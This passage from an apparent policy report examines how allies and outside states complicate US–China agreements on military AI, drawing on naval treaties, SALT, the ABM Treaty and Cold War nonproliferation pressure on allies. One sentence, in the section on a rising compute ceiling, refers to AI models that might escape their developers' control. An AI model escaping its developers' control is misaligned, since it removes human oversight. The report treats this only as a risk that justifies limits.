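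| Time | What happens | What the incident channel can do |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Tokyo does not yet know why its boat turned | Fails: Washington may know less than Beijing |
| Hours 2–6 | Tokyo tells Washington | Helps if Washington calls at once, but the boat is not American and no known rule requires a call |
| Day 1 | Chinese technicians identify the software | Helps if Washington sends technical records, hardly at all if it sends a denial |
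| Day 2 | Beijing asks who set the boat's instructions | Fails: the records are in Japan, and Japan is not on the line |
| Day 3 | Chinese commanders propose seizing a Japanese vessel | Helps if Washington can say what it will do about the boats, and then does it |
| Week 2 | Chinese media publish photographs of the American software | Fails: a private channel cannot calm the public |

Finding American software aboard should hardly change Beijing's view of whether Washington approved the attack. Suppose Chinese officials start with a 0.2 probability that it did. They would expect to find the software with a probability of 0.95 if Washington had approved the attack and 0.9 if it had not, because Japan buys so much American equipment. The discovery would therefore raise their suspicion only to 0.21.

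A record of a live data link matters more. The boat's computer shows that an American aircraft was sending it the positions of nearby ships. Allies share such data routinely, so Chinese officials give this a probability of 0.2 if Washington did not approve an attack and 0.6 if it did. Their suspicion rises to

(0.2 × 0.95 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.114 / 0.258 ≈ 0.44.

Washington could now use the channel to give China the American recording of everything the aircraft sent. An innocent American government would dislike revealing how the link works, so suppose China thinks it would do this with a probability of 0.6. A guilty one would have to forge the recording, so China puts that probability at 0.3. China's estimate of the probability that Washington is guilty would then fall to about 0.28. The channel would have reduced suspicion, but only because Washington revealed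 something it would rather have kept secret.

These measures don't help if the other government doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders may also want time to settle their own position before they talk.

The Japanese and Chinese defence ministries opened a hotline in 2023, and Japan could use it to explain the boat's instructions itself. A Taiwanese boat would make matters much worse, because Beijing cut off official contact with Taipei in 2016. Every question about the boat would have to go through Washington, and each answer would make Washington look more like the boat's real owner.

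The American promise to defend Japan adds a risk. The 1960 treaty covers attacks on territory under Japanese administration, so a clash in the strait might not trigger it, but a Chinese strike on the boat's base in Okinawa would. The United States and China could still truthfully say that they had kept the Shenzhen understanding, because one collision is hardly a major military operation and Japan never agreed to the understanding.

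### The decision in Geneva

A rule that bound both Japan and China would have to come from a wider forum. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a conference in Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their experts two years to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

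The conference decides by consensus, so any one party can block a text. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2:00 a.m. on the last night, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, though in his account the final objections came from Russia.

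Allies did not simply follow their great powers. The table draws mostly on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September.

| State | Tie | Position on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | US ally | One of seven states that proposed negotiating a binding protocol |
| Norway, Philippines | US allies | Wanted a mandate to negotiate |
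| France | US ally | Willing to negotiate, but ready to accept less |
| Japan, South Korea | US allies | Wanted talks to continue with the major military powers inside |
| Turkey | US ally | Opposed any step towards a binding instrument |
| Israel | US partner | Would continue talks that do not prejudge the outcome |
| India | US partner | Wanted more deliberation and no stigma on the technology |
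| Singapore | US partner | Thought a treaty without the leading military powers would achieve little |
| Russia | Chinese partner | Saw no need for new restrictions |
| Pakistan | Chinese partner | Pressed the November conference for a decision |

China said very little beyond asking for a "mutually acceptable mandate", and did not say what it should contain. The United States praised the experts' definition and suggested that states exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to these weapons.

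The United States has moved away from most of its allies on military AI. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on responsible military use of the technology, which Japan, South Korea and most NATO members endorsed and China did not. In 2024 it voted for a UN resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi, while 167 states voted in favour. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a joint declaration, Reuters reported, but the United States and China did not.

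A government can also vote in support of talks and still go on building the boats. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticizes the text, which the Philippines and Belgium co-sponsored, for not calling for negotiations to start.

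### Could battlefield use lead to limits?

Some of this fighting might make an agreement easier to reach. Armies learn where a weapon fails by using it, and governments that have seen those failures may know better what to forbid. At the September meeting, Ireland argued that growing battlefield use made the problem more acute, and India wanted a forum for states to compare their practice. The experts also agreed that month on a definition that the American delegate said had "long eluded" them. By then they had several years of evidence from Ukraine and Gaza, though nobody has shown that it changed any delegation's position.

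The same text shows the limits of this hope. Brazil complained that the final version had dropped earlier demands that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace what the weapons did. Austria blamed late changes by "a few delegations". Russia, which has as much experience of these drones as anyone, told the meeting that they had big advantages and could even help armies comply with the law, so states may learn from the battlefield that a weapon is too useful to give up.

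Governments have banned some weapons only after their wide use in war, and others before. Poison gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War before governments banned its use in 1925. But in 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had widely used them. People disagree about how common autonomous weapons already are. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) think that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few places, but that such weapons are not yet in wide use. If they are right, there is still some time to agree on a ban before these weapons spread.

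A promise between the United States and China to put nuclear forces off limits to autonomous attack would not have stopped Ukraine from launching Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers. Yet the operation may be the best reason to hope for such a promise. The United States and China also park nuclear-capable bombers in the open, and both could see from the pictures what a truckload of cheap drones might do to those aircraft. That gives them a common reason to agree.

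## Treaty clauses for outsiders' actions

The United States and China can agree in advance how an outsider's action will change their own obligations, even though their agreement cannot bind countries such as Ukraine or Japan. Negotiators have put such clauses into arms treaties for about a century. Washington and Beijing have announced none for AI, so what follows on AI is inference, except where it draws on two published proposals.

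### The escalator clause

Five naval powers signed the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* in London on 22 April 1930, but Part III, which limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. Italy had demanded a fleet equal to France's, France had refused, and both stayed out of Part III. Britain could not ignore French and Italian warships in the Mediterranean and wanted a way to respond if their numbers grew.

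Article 21 let a party build beyond its limits if it decided that its security was "materially affected by new construction of any Power" not bound by them. The party had to tell the other two how much it would add to which category of ship, and why, but it did not need their consent. The others could then make a "proportionate increase" in the same category, and all three were to consult promptly. In 1930 people called this a "safeguarding" or "escape" clause. By 1936 the usual name was "escalator", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936).

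The parties made most use of Article 21 in the treaty's last year. Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its quota of 150,000 tons (Hansard, 1936). *World Navies* (Gisborne Times, 1936) reported that the US State Department had no objection, provided that Britain took responsibility by invoking the article. When Britain did so, the United States announced that it would "very reluctantly" keep an extra 40,000 tons too. The newspaper report *America Follows Suit* said that Japan chose to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines.

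Britain was exceeding its destroyer quota by about 27 per cent. The same percentage of Japan's 105,500-ton destroyer quota would have been about 28,000 tons. Japan's total was slightly less, at 26,657 tons, but more than half of it was in submarines, a category Britain had not asked to enlarge. Bingham, the American ambassador, reported to Washington that a Foreign Office official had told him the submarines were not very alarming, though the British could not see how Japan had reached its figures (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*).

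The Americans objected to the switch and suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 itself. On 17 December 1936, two weeks before the treaty expired, a Japanese diplomat told the State Department that his government was ready to do so. He cited "the requirements of national defense in the present international situation" and named no other country's ships. The American reply, attached to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, accepted Japan as "the sole judge" of whether its security required the increase. A clause meant to address French and Italian shipbuilding had become a formality that any party could complete for any reason. This did little harm in 1936, because the ships were old and the treaty was about to end.

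A successor treaty applied the idea to a more important matter, the size of battleships. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which the United States, France and Britain signed in 1936, capped battleships at 35,000 tons but let its members build larger ones if an outsider did. Early in 1938 the three asked Japan, which was now outside the treaty, whether it was building battleships of 46,000 tons, Time reported. Japan would not tell them, and in June they raised their limit to 45,000 tons. They had relied on a rumour that understated the size of Japan's new ships, which actually displaced more than 60,000 tons.

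### A compute ceiling that can rise

A flexible limit lets an agreement survive an outsider's build-up. In the earlier hypothetical, the deal between A and B failed in year two because A's ally C kept arming. With an escalator clause, B could have added some units and stayed in the deal. But a government that wants to expand anyway can use the clause as an excuse, and one party's increase gives the others a reason to ask for their own.

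The right to match is a particular problem when the outsider is an ally of one of the parties. If Britain enlarged its fleet because of France, a matching American increase left it no worse off against France. But if China added chips because of Japan, a US ally, and the United States then added as many, China would have gained nothing against the two combined.

Suppose a treaty limits the United States and China to 10 million AI chips each, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100). America's allies have 1 million between them at the signing, and their total grows by half each year. China's ceiling rises by one chip for every two that inspectors verify the allies have added. The increase is capped at 1 million, at which point the American and Chinese governments must consult. China counts an allied chip as half an American one, so the lead it worries about is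 the American ceiling plus half the allied chips, minus its own ceiling.

| Millions of chips | Signing | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied chips | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| China's ceiling under the clause | 10.00 | 10.25 | 10.63 | 11.00 (limit) |
| American lead if both ceilings stay at 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| American lead if only China's ceiling rises | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
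| American lead if the United States matches China | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.69 |

If only China's ceiling rises, the lead stays at half a million chips until China reaches the limit, late in the third year. If the United States may match each increase, China faces the same lead as it would without the clause, and the two powers together have 2 million more chips. The clause therefore works only if the party whose ally triggered it gives up the right to match the other's increases. That would be hard to win support for in Washington. In 1974 President Ford told Brezhnev that Congress and the public would accept only equal totals.

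The problem is still small when consultation begins. At the end of year three, the lead is 190,000 chips larger than at the signing. The United States could respond by switching off 190,000 of its own chips, under 2 per cent of its ceiling, or by persuading an ally to stop adding more. Without the limit, the allies would in effect set China's ceiling, which would reach 13.3 million chips by year five.

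Someone would have to certify the allied numbers. If each government judged for itself, as in 1936, China would have reason to overestimate them and the United States to underestimate them. A joint body could work from factory records and visits, but allies might refuse to admit its inspectors. The treaty could then count a closed site at the highest plausible figure. If estimates for a site ran from 100,000 to 300,000 chips, China would gain 150,000 chips instead of 50,000, which would give Washington a motive to press the ally to admit inspectors.

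This clause suits a limit on the total number of chips much better than a limit on the size of single training runs. If a French company trained a model above the agreed size, raising the ceiling would let the United States and China train the kind of model they had agreed was too dangerous. Building more missiles can restore a balance between two rivals, but building more models that might escape their developers' control doesn't make the first one safer.

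### Bans on transfer

The two powers could instead promise not to help outsiders build up. In Article IX of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised "not to transfer to other States" such defences or their components. They added an agreed statement that the ban also covered blueprints and technical descriptions made for building them.

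The American delegation told the Soviets that the article set no precedent for offensive missiles. Britain's submarines carried American missiles, but no ally was buying defences against long-range missiles, so the United States lost nothing by agreeing not to supply them. The ban's weakness was that it did not cover defences against shorter-range missiles, so the United States could supply allies with the Patriot system and help Israel develop the Arrow. As these systems improved, they became harder to distinguish from the defences the ban covered. The United States and Russia spent several years in the 1990s negotiating where to draw the line, but the rules they signed in 1997 never came into force.

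Almost everything that an AI ban would cover is already on sale. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has some of the most detailed rules on outsiders' actions.

| What reaches the outsider | Main difficulty | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Smuggling and resale | Presumption that sales to non-members will be refused |
| Chipmaking machines | They go on producing chips for years | The same for non-members; sales to members need American and Chinese consent |
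| Cloud access | Nothing crosses a border, and a reseller can hide the customer | Allowed, because inspectors monitor the chips; a ban is possible later |
| Model weights | One copy is enough | Models already published stay in use, but nobody may retrain them on a large scale |
| Staff | People can leave without their government's help | Members may not fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research |

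Published model weights would cause the most trouble between Washington and Beijing. Nearly all Chinese models are open source, so if publication counted as a transfer, China would have to change how most of its AI companies do business. If it did not count, a third country could download models that the treaty barred anyone from sending it. The two governments might agree to count publication as a transfer only when a model exceeds a set level of capability, whoever publishes it.

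A treaty could measure cloud access in chip-hours. The forbidden training run in the earlier inspection example took about 69 million chip-hours, so a treaty might require notice whenever a foreign customer bought more than a tenth of that in 90 days. A determined government would probably get round this by having several customers pool their purchases. The movement of staff would be even harder to control. A treaty could forbid a government to lend engineers to an ally's laboratory, but the United States would be unlikely to stop a researcher who resigned from one company and moved to Paris to join another.

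### Circumvention and existing cooperation

A government could also get around a limit by having an ally do the forbidden work. Article XII of SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), was a non-circumvention clause in which each party promised not to evade the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Moscow had wanted an explicit ban on transferring missiles, but Washington refused.

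Eleven days after signing SALT II, the United States assured its NATO allies that the treaty's article on circumvention added nothing to its other obligations and would not interfere with nuclear cooperation between them. In July 1980 it agreed to sell Britain the Trident missile. Moscow could have called the sale circumvention, since it gave an ally a better version of a weapon that SALT II limited. Washington could have answered that Britain had bought American missiles since 1962 and was replacing them. The wording supports either reading. The Senate never voted on SALT II, so the clause had no legal force and could not settle the matter.

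Later treaties dealt with the British case openly. Article XIII of New START banned transfers of strategic arms to third parties but exempted "patterns of cooperation" that existed when the two governments signed, so Britain could keep drawing its Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. The exemption probably prevented a quarrel, because Moscow accepted an arrangement it could not stop and Washington accepted a ban on new ones. But it did not specify how much an existing arrangement could expand before it counted as new. A government could also start as many joint projects as possible before signing so that they would be exempt.

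An American company that trained a forbidden model through a subsidiary in Norway would clearly breach a non-circumvention clause in an AI agreement, while a French company that trained one with French money would not. Most suspected breaches would fall between these two cases. If American officials encouraged the French project, or an American supplier gave it priority for chips, whether that was circumvention would depend on what the American government intended. A better clause would list facts that inspectors can check, such as who owns the chips, who pays for the training run and who receives the weights.

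An exemption for existing cooperation would have to be broad. The United States would want it to cover American-run data centres in the Gulf and chips made in Taiwan, and China could ask for the same treatment for its companies' open-weight releases and its supply of computing equipment to Pakistan. A list of named projects, each with a maximum number of chips, would be safer than general wording, but it would oblige both governments to disclose projects they might prefer to keep secret.

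### Consultation

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 so they could argue about compliance in private. Under both the ABM Treaty and SALT II, its tasks included considering "possible changes in the strategic situation" that affected the treaty. The phrase was broad enough to cover an ally's missiles, so Moscow could have raised British and French submarines at the commission without threatening to withdraw.

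The commission could discuss disputes but not decide them. In 1983 the United States began raising complaints there about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, whose location violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar tracked satellites, and admitted the violation only in 1989, after Gorbachev changed its policy. Such a body also depends on both governments attending. New START's commission last met in October 2021. Russia postponed the next session days before it was due to open in Cairo in November 2022, although the war in Ukraine had made consultation more necessary.

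For AI, Scher and colleagues propose a much faster timetable. A member accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the procedure covers only complaints against other members. If a complaint concerned a Japanese data centre and Japan had not joined, the United States would have to answer for records it did not hold. A two-power commission could invite the ally to attend its discussion of the complaint. The ally might welcome the chance to defend itself, though Chinese officials could take its presence beside the Americans as evidence that the two countries were acting together.

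### Leaving for supreme interests

When consultation fails, the only remedy most arms treaties offer is withdrawal. The withdrawal clause of the 1972 Interim Agreement, in the text published by FAS, required a withdrawing party to name the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its supreme interests, but did not let the other party reject that statement.

The ABM Treaty had the same kind of clause, and its end is the clearest case of a great power citing outsiders as the reason for leaving a two-party agreement. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against "terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The concern was real, since North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. But Bush already disliked the treaty and had campaigned for missile defence before he took office, so outsiders'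 missiles were probably a real cause of the withdrawal but also a convenient one.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an AI agreement should end. He surveys earlier treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and finds that none sets out particular conditions that would end the whole treaty. Most deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. He rates the "extraordinary events" clause high for preserving sovereignty, but low for how accurately it tracks whether AI has become safe and for how easily others can verify a state's claim under it.

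Finke would still include the clause, mainly because of outsiders. He assumes that the NATO members and China sign a limit on training compute, and that an outside country that was well behind then acquires enough chips for a training run at that limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest large centre so far took about four months to build, so he proposes four months' notice. That is short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Without such an outsider, he would leave the clause out.

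The four-month notice period is short enough only if members detect the construction as soon as it starts. If they detected it in the third month and gave notice then, they would not be free of the treaty until the seventh, three months after the centre could have opened. Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are not in NATO, so Finke's outsiders could include American allies and partners. A government that wanted to leave could then cite a friendly country's data centre as its extraordinary event.

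He also proposes that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the limit. If the members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Unlike the older exit clauses, this would give a government alarmed by an ally's progress in year four the option of waiting for the review instead of withdrawing. But companies that expect the limit to lapse on a fixed date can prepare to race when it does.

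Members might still be able to withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause. Finke points to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and he thinks an outsider's progress is one likely example. But the convention requires that the parties did not foresee the change. If they had written an escalator clause for allied chips, they would find it hard to argue later that they had not foreseen them.

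### A draft that restrains outsiders instead

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a draft agreement that treats outsiders differently from any of these treaties. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². It is governed by an executive council whose only members at first are the United States and China, each with a veto. By the drafters' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

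The draft has no escalator clause that would let the two powers match an outsider. If a risk is urgent, the head of its technical body can change the compute limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This power is meant mainly for tightening the limit, because the drafters expect better methods to make small training runs more dangerous. They believe that a superintelligent AI built anywhere would threaten everyone, so letting others catch up with the builder would make matters worse.

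Members would therefore try to stop the outsider, first by denying it chips and chipmaking machines, then through sanctions and other pressure, and as a last resort through "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate for a measured strike or treat it as a provocation.

The draft makes no exception for allies, so the United States could face two obligations it cannot both meet. If France stayed outside and kept training large models, the agreement would allow China to strike a French data centre. The United States would have promised China not to retaliate, but the North Atlantic Treaty commits it to treating such a strike as an attack on itself. A clause like SALT II's Article XIII, which barred the parties from taking on obligations that conflicted with SALT II, would not help, because the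 NATO promise is older. Washington would almost certainly demand an exception for its treaty allies, and China would then question the value of a ban that exempted the countries most able to break it.

The withdrawal rules are equally strict. A member may leave for the traditional "extraordinary events", but only after 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke suggests. During that year it must hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. After leaving, it can still be subject to Protective Actions. These rules are meant to prevent a government from joining, building up its industry under the agreement's protection and then leaving.

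Finke wants a short notice period so that members can respond to an outsider, but under the draft, a member that leaves because of an outsider loses the means to respond. A government that thought Japan was about to overtake it would gain nothing by giving notice and might prefer to cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. One of the stronger options they mention is to place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if a member withdrew. The agreement would then depend partly on outside governments that the two powers cannot command.

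### The case against signing

Some American critics oppose any binding terms with China, however well drafted. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before a Trump–Xi summit, gives two historical reasons. Japan openly left the naval treaties and built as it liked, after the powers that stayed had spent years designing fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. The critics expect an AI agreement to encourage both kinds of betrayal, because cheating is easy and compliance is hard to verify.

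The Soviet example is more troubling, since no escalator or exit clause helps a government that does not know it has been cheated. The naval example is less one-sided than the R Street Institute suggests. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the limits bound it until the end of 1936, and in its last weeks as a party it was still asking permission to keep some old submarines. The other powers had two years' warning and raised their own battleship limit in 1938. Compliance still put them at some disadvantage. Britain armed its new battleships with 14-inch guns because it had ordered them before it knew that Japan would reject that limit. The United States waited and fitted 16-inch guns. An escalator clause is less useful to a country that has to place its orders early.

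The R Street Institute also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count doesn't measure what it can do. The proposals described here would instead count chips and operations, which inspectors can do if they are given access. Much of the objection still holds, because a fixed limit on operations restrains less each year, even if inspectors count accurately.

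Clauses about outsiders give American opponents another argument, which the institute does not make. The United States has many more allies than China, so an escalator tied to allied chips would raise China's ceiling far more often than America's, and China could bring complaints about Dutch, French and Japanese companies to every meeting of a joint commission. Part of this would be fair, since allied chips add to American strength. But a senator could reasonably ask why the United States should give up some of its own permitted chips because of decisions it did not make and could not prevent. A negotiator could answer with a low share for allied chips and a firm upper limit, which would make the clause easier to ratify but less reassuring to Beijing.

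The critics do support talks. The R Street Institute favours regular contact, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and it cites the Cold War hotline as a success. A consultative commission is the only device described here that could work without limits on AI. The two governments could start one under their existing dialogue and put allied programmes on its agenda. But with no limits in force, China would have little to gain from complaining and the United States would have little reason to respond.

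## Bringing allies in and holding them back

An escalator clause or a ban on transfers changes what the United States and China owe each other, but it does not stop an ally from acting. To stop an ally, a great power has to pressure it directly or give it a reason to take part. The United States has long experience with this because many of its allies and partners have wanted nuclear weapons.

### South Korea's reprocessing plant

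President Park Chung Hee of South Korea authorised a secret nuclear weapons programme in late 1974. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) traces his interest mainly to President Nixon's opening to China in 1971, which Washington had not discussed with Seoul beforehand. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) gives more weight to the American decision in 1970 to withdraw about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. In both accounts, Park feared abandonment in Snyder's sense. If Hayes and colleagues are right, an American approach to a rival helped push an ally to seek nuclear weapons.

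South Korean President Park Chung Hee was buying a reprocessing plant from France that could have produced 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs. Two White House aides warned in *158. Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* that North Korea would ask its allies for the same capability, and that China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their territory.

The first American threats concerned money and technology. In September 1975 Ambassador Richard Sneider told the South Korean foreign ministry that South Korea was risking an American loan for Kori II, its second power reactor. According to *156. Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, Washington would support South Korean participation in a multinational reprocessing plant in East Asia if Seoul cancelled its own. A later memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, proposed a moratorium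 that would let Park back down without losing face while the United States expanded its help with less sensitive nuclear projects.

South Korean officials refused through the autumn. Their best argument was that Japan was buying a much larger plant from the French. Sneider reported that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

The suppliers helped by taking Washington's side. France would accept a cancellation if its company recovered its costs. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor, also opposed the plant and had already used the sale to press Park to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Park gave up the plant in January 1976. That December he suspended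 the whole weapons programme, after American officials told his ministers that the programme threatened the alliance.

Hayes and colleagues nevertheless think that reassurance was the main reason. American commanders had rewritten their war plan to go on the offensive if the North attacked. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border, the United States sent warships and bombers in a stronger show of force than Park expected. A 1978 CIA report also noted that Park's weapons scientists had achieved little. Since all of these gave Park reason to stop, nobody can say how much the threats would have achieved alone.

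The suspension did not last, and missile work resumed in September 1977, months after President Carter had ordered an American division and the American nuclear weapons out of the country. In mid-1977, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States could solve the problem by giving his country the same nuclear protection as Japan. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) recounts that this baffled the American ambassador, because South Korea already had that protection. Washington's reassurance had apparently not reached some of the people it was meant for.

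### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States until the start of 1980, so it was an ally when this episode began and a partner when it ended in 1988. A Taiwanese nuclear bomb would have directly disturbed relations between Washington and Beijing as the two governments were moving towards full diplomatic ties.

*The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) describes three years of secret American pressure on Taiwan. In 1976 Washington learned that Taiwan was discussing reprocessing equipment with European companies, and Taiwan promised to stop. In January 1977 inspectors found that officials had apparently tried to hide an exit in a research reactor's fuel pond, through which they could have removed fuel rods unseen. The State Department demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor and redirect its research to electricity, and drafted the reply it wanted from Premier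 Chiang Ching-kuo.

Chiang accepted the main demands in April. The next year another American team saw signs of secret uranium enrichment. Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but promised again that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons.

In addition to Taiwan's promises, Washington required extra checks, had Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities, and asked for American-supplied plutonium back, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. It also kept working with Taiwanese scientists on permitted research, partly to see what they were doing. Taiwan tried again in the 1980s, but an informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, told Washington about a secret plant. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* relayed a report that Taiwan had stopped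 building the plant under American pressure. Taiwan also shut the research reactor permanently.

### When pressure works

The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy studied how the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. His theory, which Miller (2016) summarises in *Article Review 50*, is that an ally in danger will want its own bomb however firm its protector's guarantee looks, because the guarantee may not last. To stop the ally, the great power must threaten to withdraw its protection and promise to maintain it if the ally complies. The threat works if the ally depends heavily on that protection. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so protection alone was not enough to prevent this.

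Lanoszka doubts that threatening to abandon an ally will stop it from seeking nuclear weapons. If fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, the threat should make matters worse. He thinks a great power's best leverage is an ally's economic and technological dependence, and that it is easier to keep an ally from becoming interested in nuclear weapons than to change its mind later. The South Korean case can't show which kind of threat works better, because Washington used both. Seoul refused for months while the reactor loan was at risk, which counts slightly against Lanoszka's view, but Park gave up the French plant long before he suspended the rest of the programme.

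Miller's study, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), supports the point about timing. Since Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred governments from starting nuclear programmes but have not halted those already under way. Lanoszka objects that Washington pressed Seoul and Taipei quietly, so other governments may have learned little from it. But secrecy served a purpose in Seoul, where the American embassy wanted in January 1976 to spare Park a "humiliating loss of face and prestige", according to the Wilson Center's *Cable, American Embassy Seoul to the Secretary of State, 'ROK Nuclear Reprocessing'* (1976). A great power may have to choose between making it easy for one ally to back down and warning the others.

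The United States failed to keep Israel and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons. Israel had no American defence treaty to lose, and France had built the Israeli reactor at Dimona. In 1963 President Kennedy warned Israel that American support would suffer unless he got reliable information about the reactor. Israel let American scientists visit about once a year but controlled what they saw. In 1968 a Pentagon official tried to make the sale of 50 Phantom fighters depend on Israeli nuclear commitments, but President Johnson overruled him. Historians believe that President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding in 1969, under which Israel would neither test nor declare a bomb and Washington would stop pressing.

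Throughout this period, Israel repeatedly said it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, without saying what "introduce" meant. This resembles what *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Kim 2025) calls demand evasion, in which a state avoids answering its protector's repeated demand without provoking punishment.

Opposing the Soviet Union in Afghanistan mattered more to the United States than stopping Pakistan from building a bomb. Washington cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. A 1985 law made further aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. By then Pakistan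 had become able to build a bomb, with some help from China.

| State | What Washington could withhold | What weakened the pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Reactor loans, nuclear cooperation, the alliance | Doubts about American protection | Plant cancelled, weapons programme suspended, missile work later resumed |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Security guarantees, arms, nuclear cooperation | American moves towards Beijing | Repeated promises and relapses, but no bomb |
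| Israel, 1961–69 | Arms and political support | French technology and support in Washington | A bomb that Israel has never declared |
| Pakistan, 1979–90 | Aid and arms | The war in Afghanistan and Chinese help | A bomb, tested in 1998 |

### A request to Tokyo

An American president may also ask an ally to be quiet. On 7 November 2025, the week after Trump agreed a trade truce with Xi, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Japan's parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. China retaliated by advising its citizens not to travel to Japan. On 24 November Trump spoke to Xi, and soon afterwards to Takaichi.

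The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had advised Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan. Reuters, citing Japanese officials, reported that he had asked her not to let the dispute escalate. Japan's chief government spokesman, Minoru Kihara, denied that Trump had told her to moderate her tone. The officials were anonymous, and Kihara had an obvious reason to deny that Washington was correcting his prime minister, so it remains unclear what Trump told her. Takaichi did not withdraw her remark.

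If the reports are right, Japan's words were enough to make a president worry about his truce with China, even though Japan had not moved any ships. Private advice of this kind would do little to reassure Beijing, because the ally can deny having received it.

### Consulting allies during the talks

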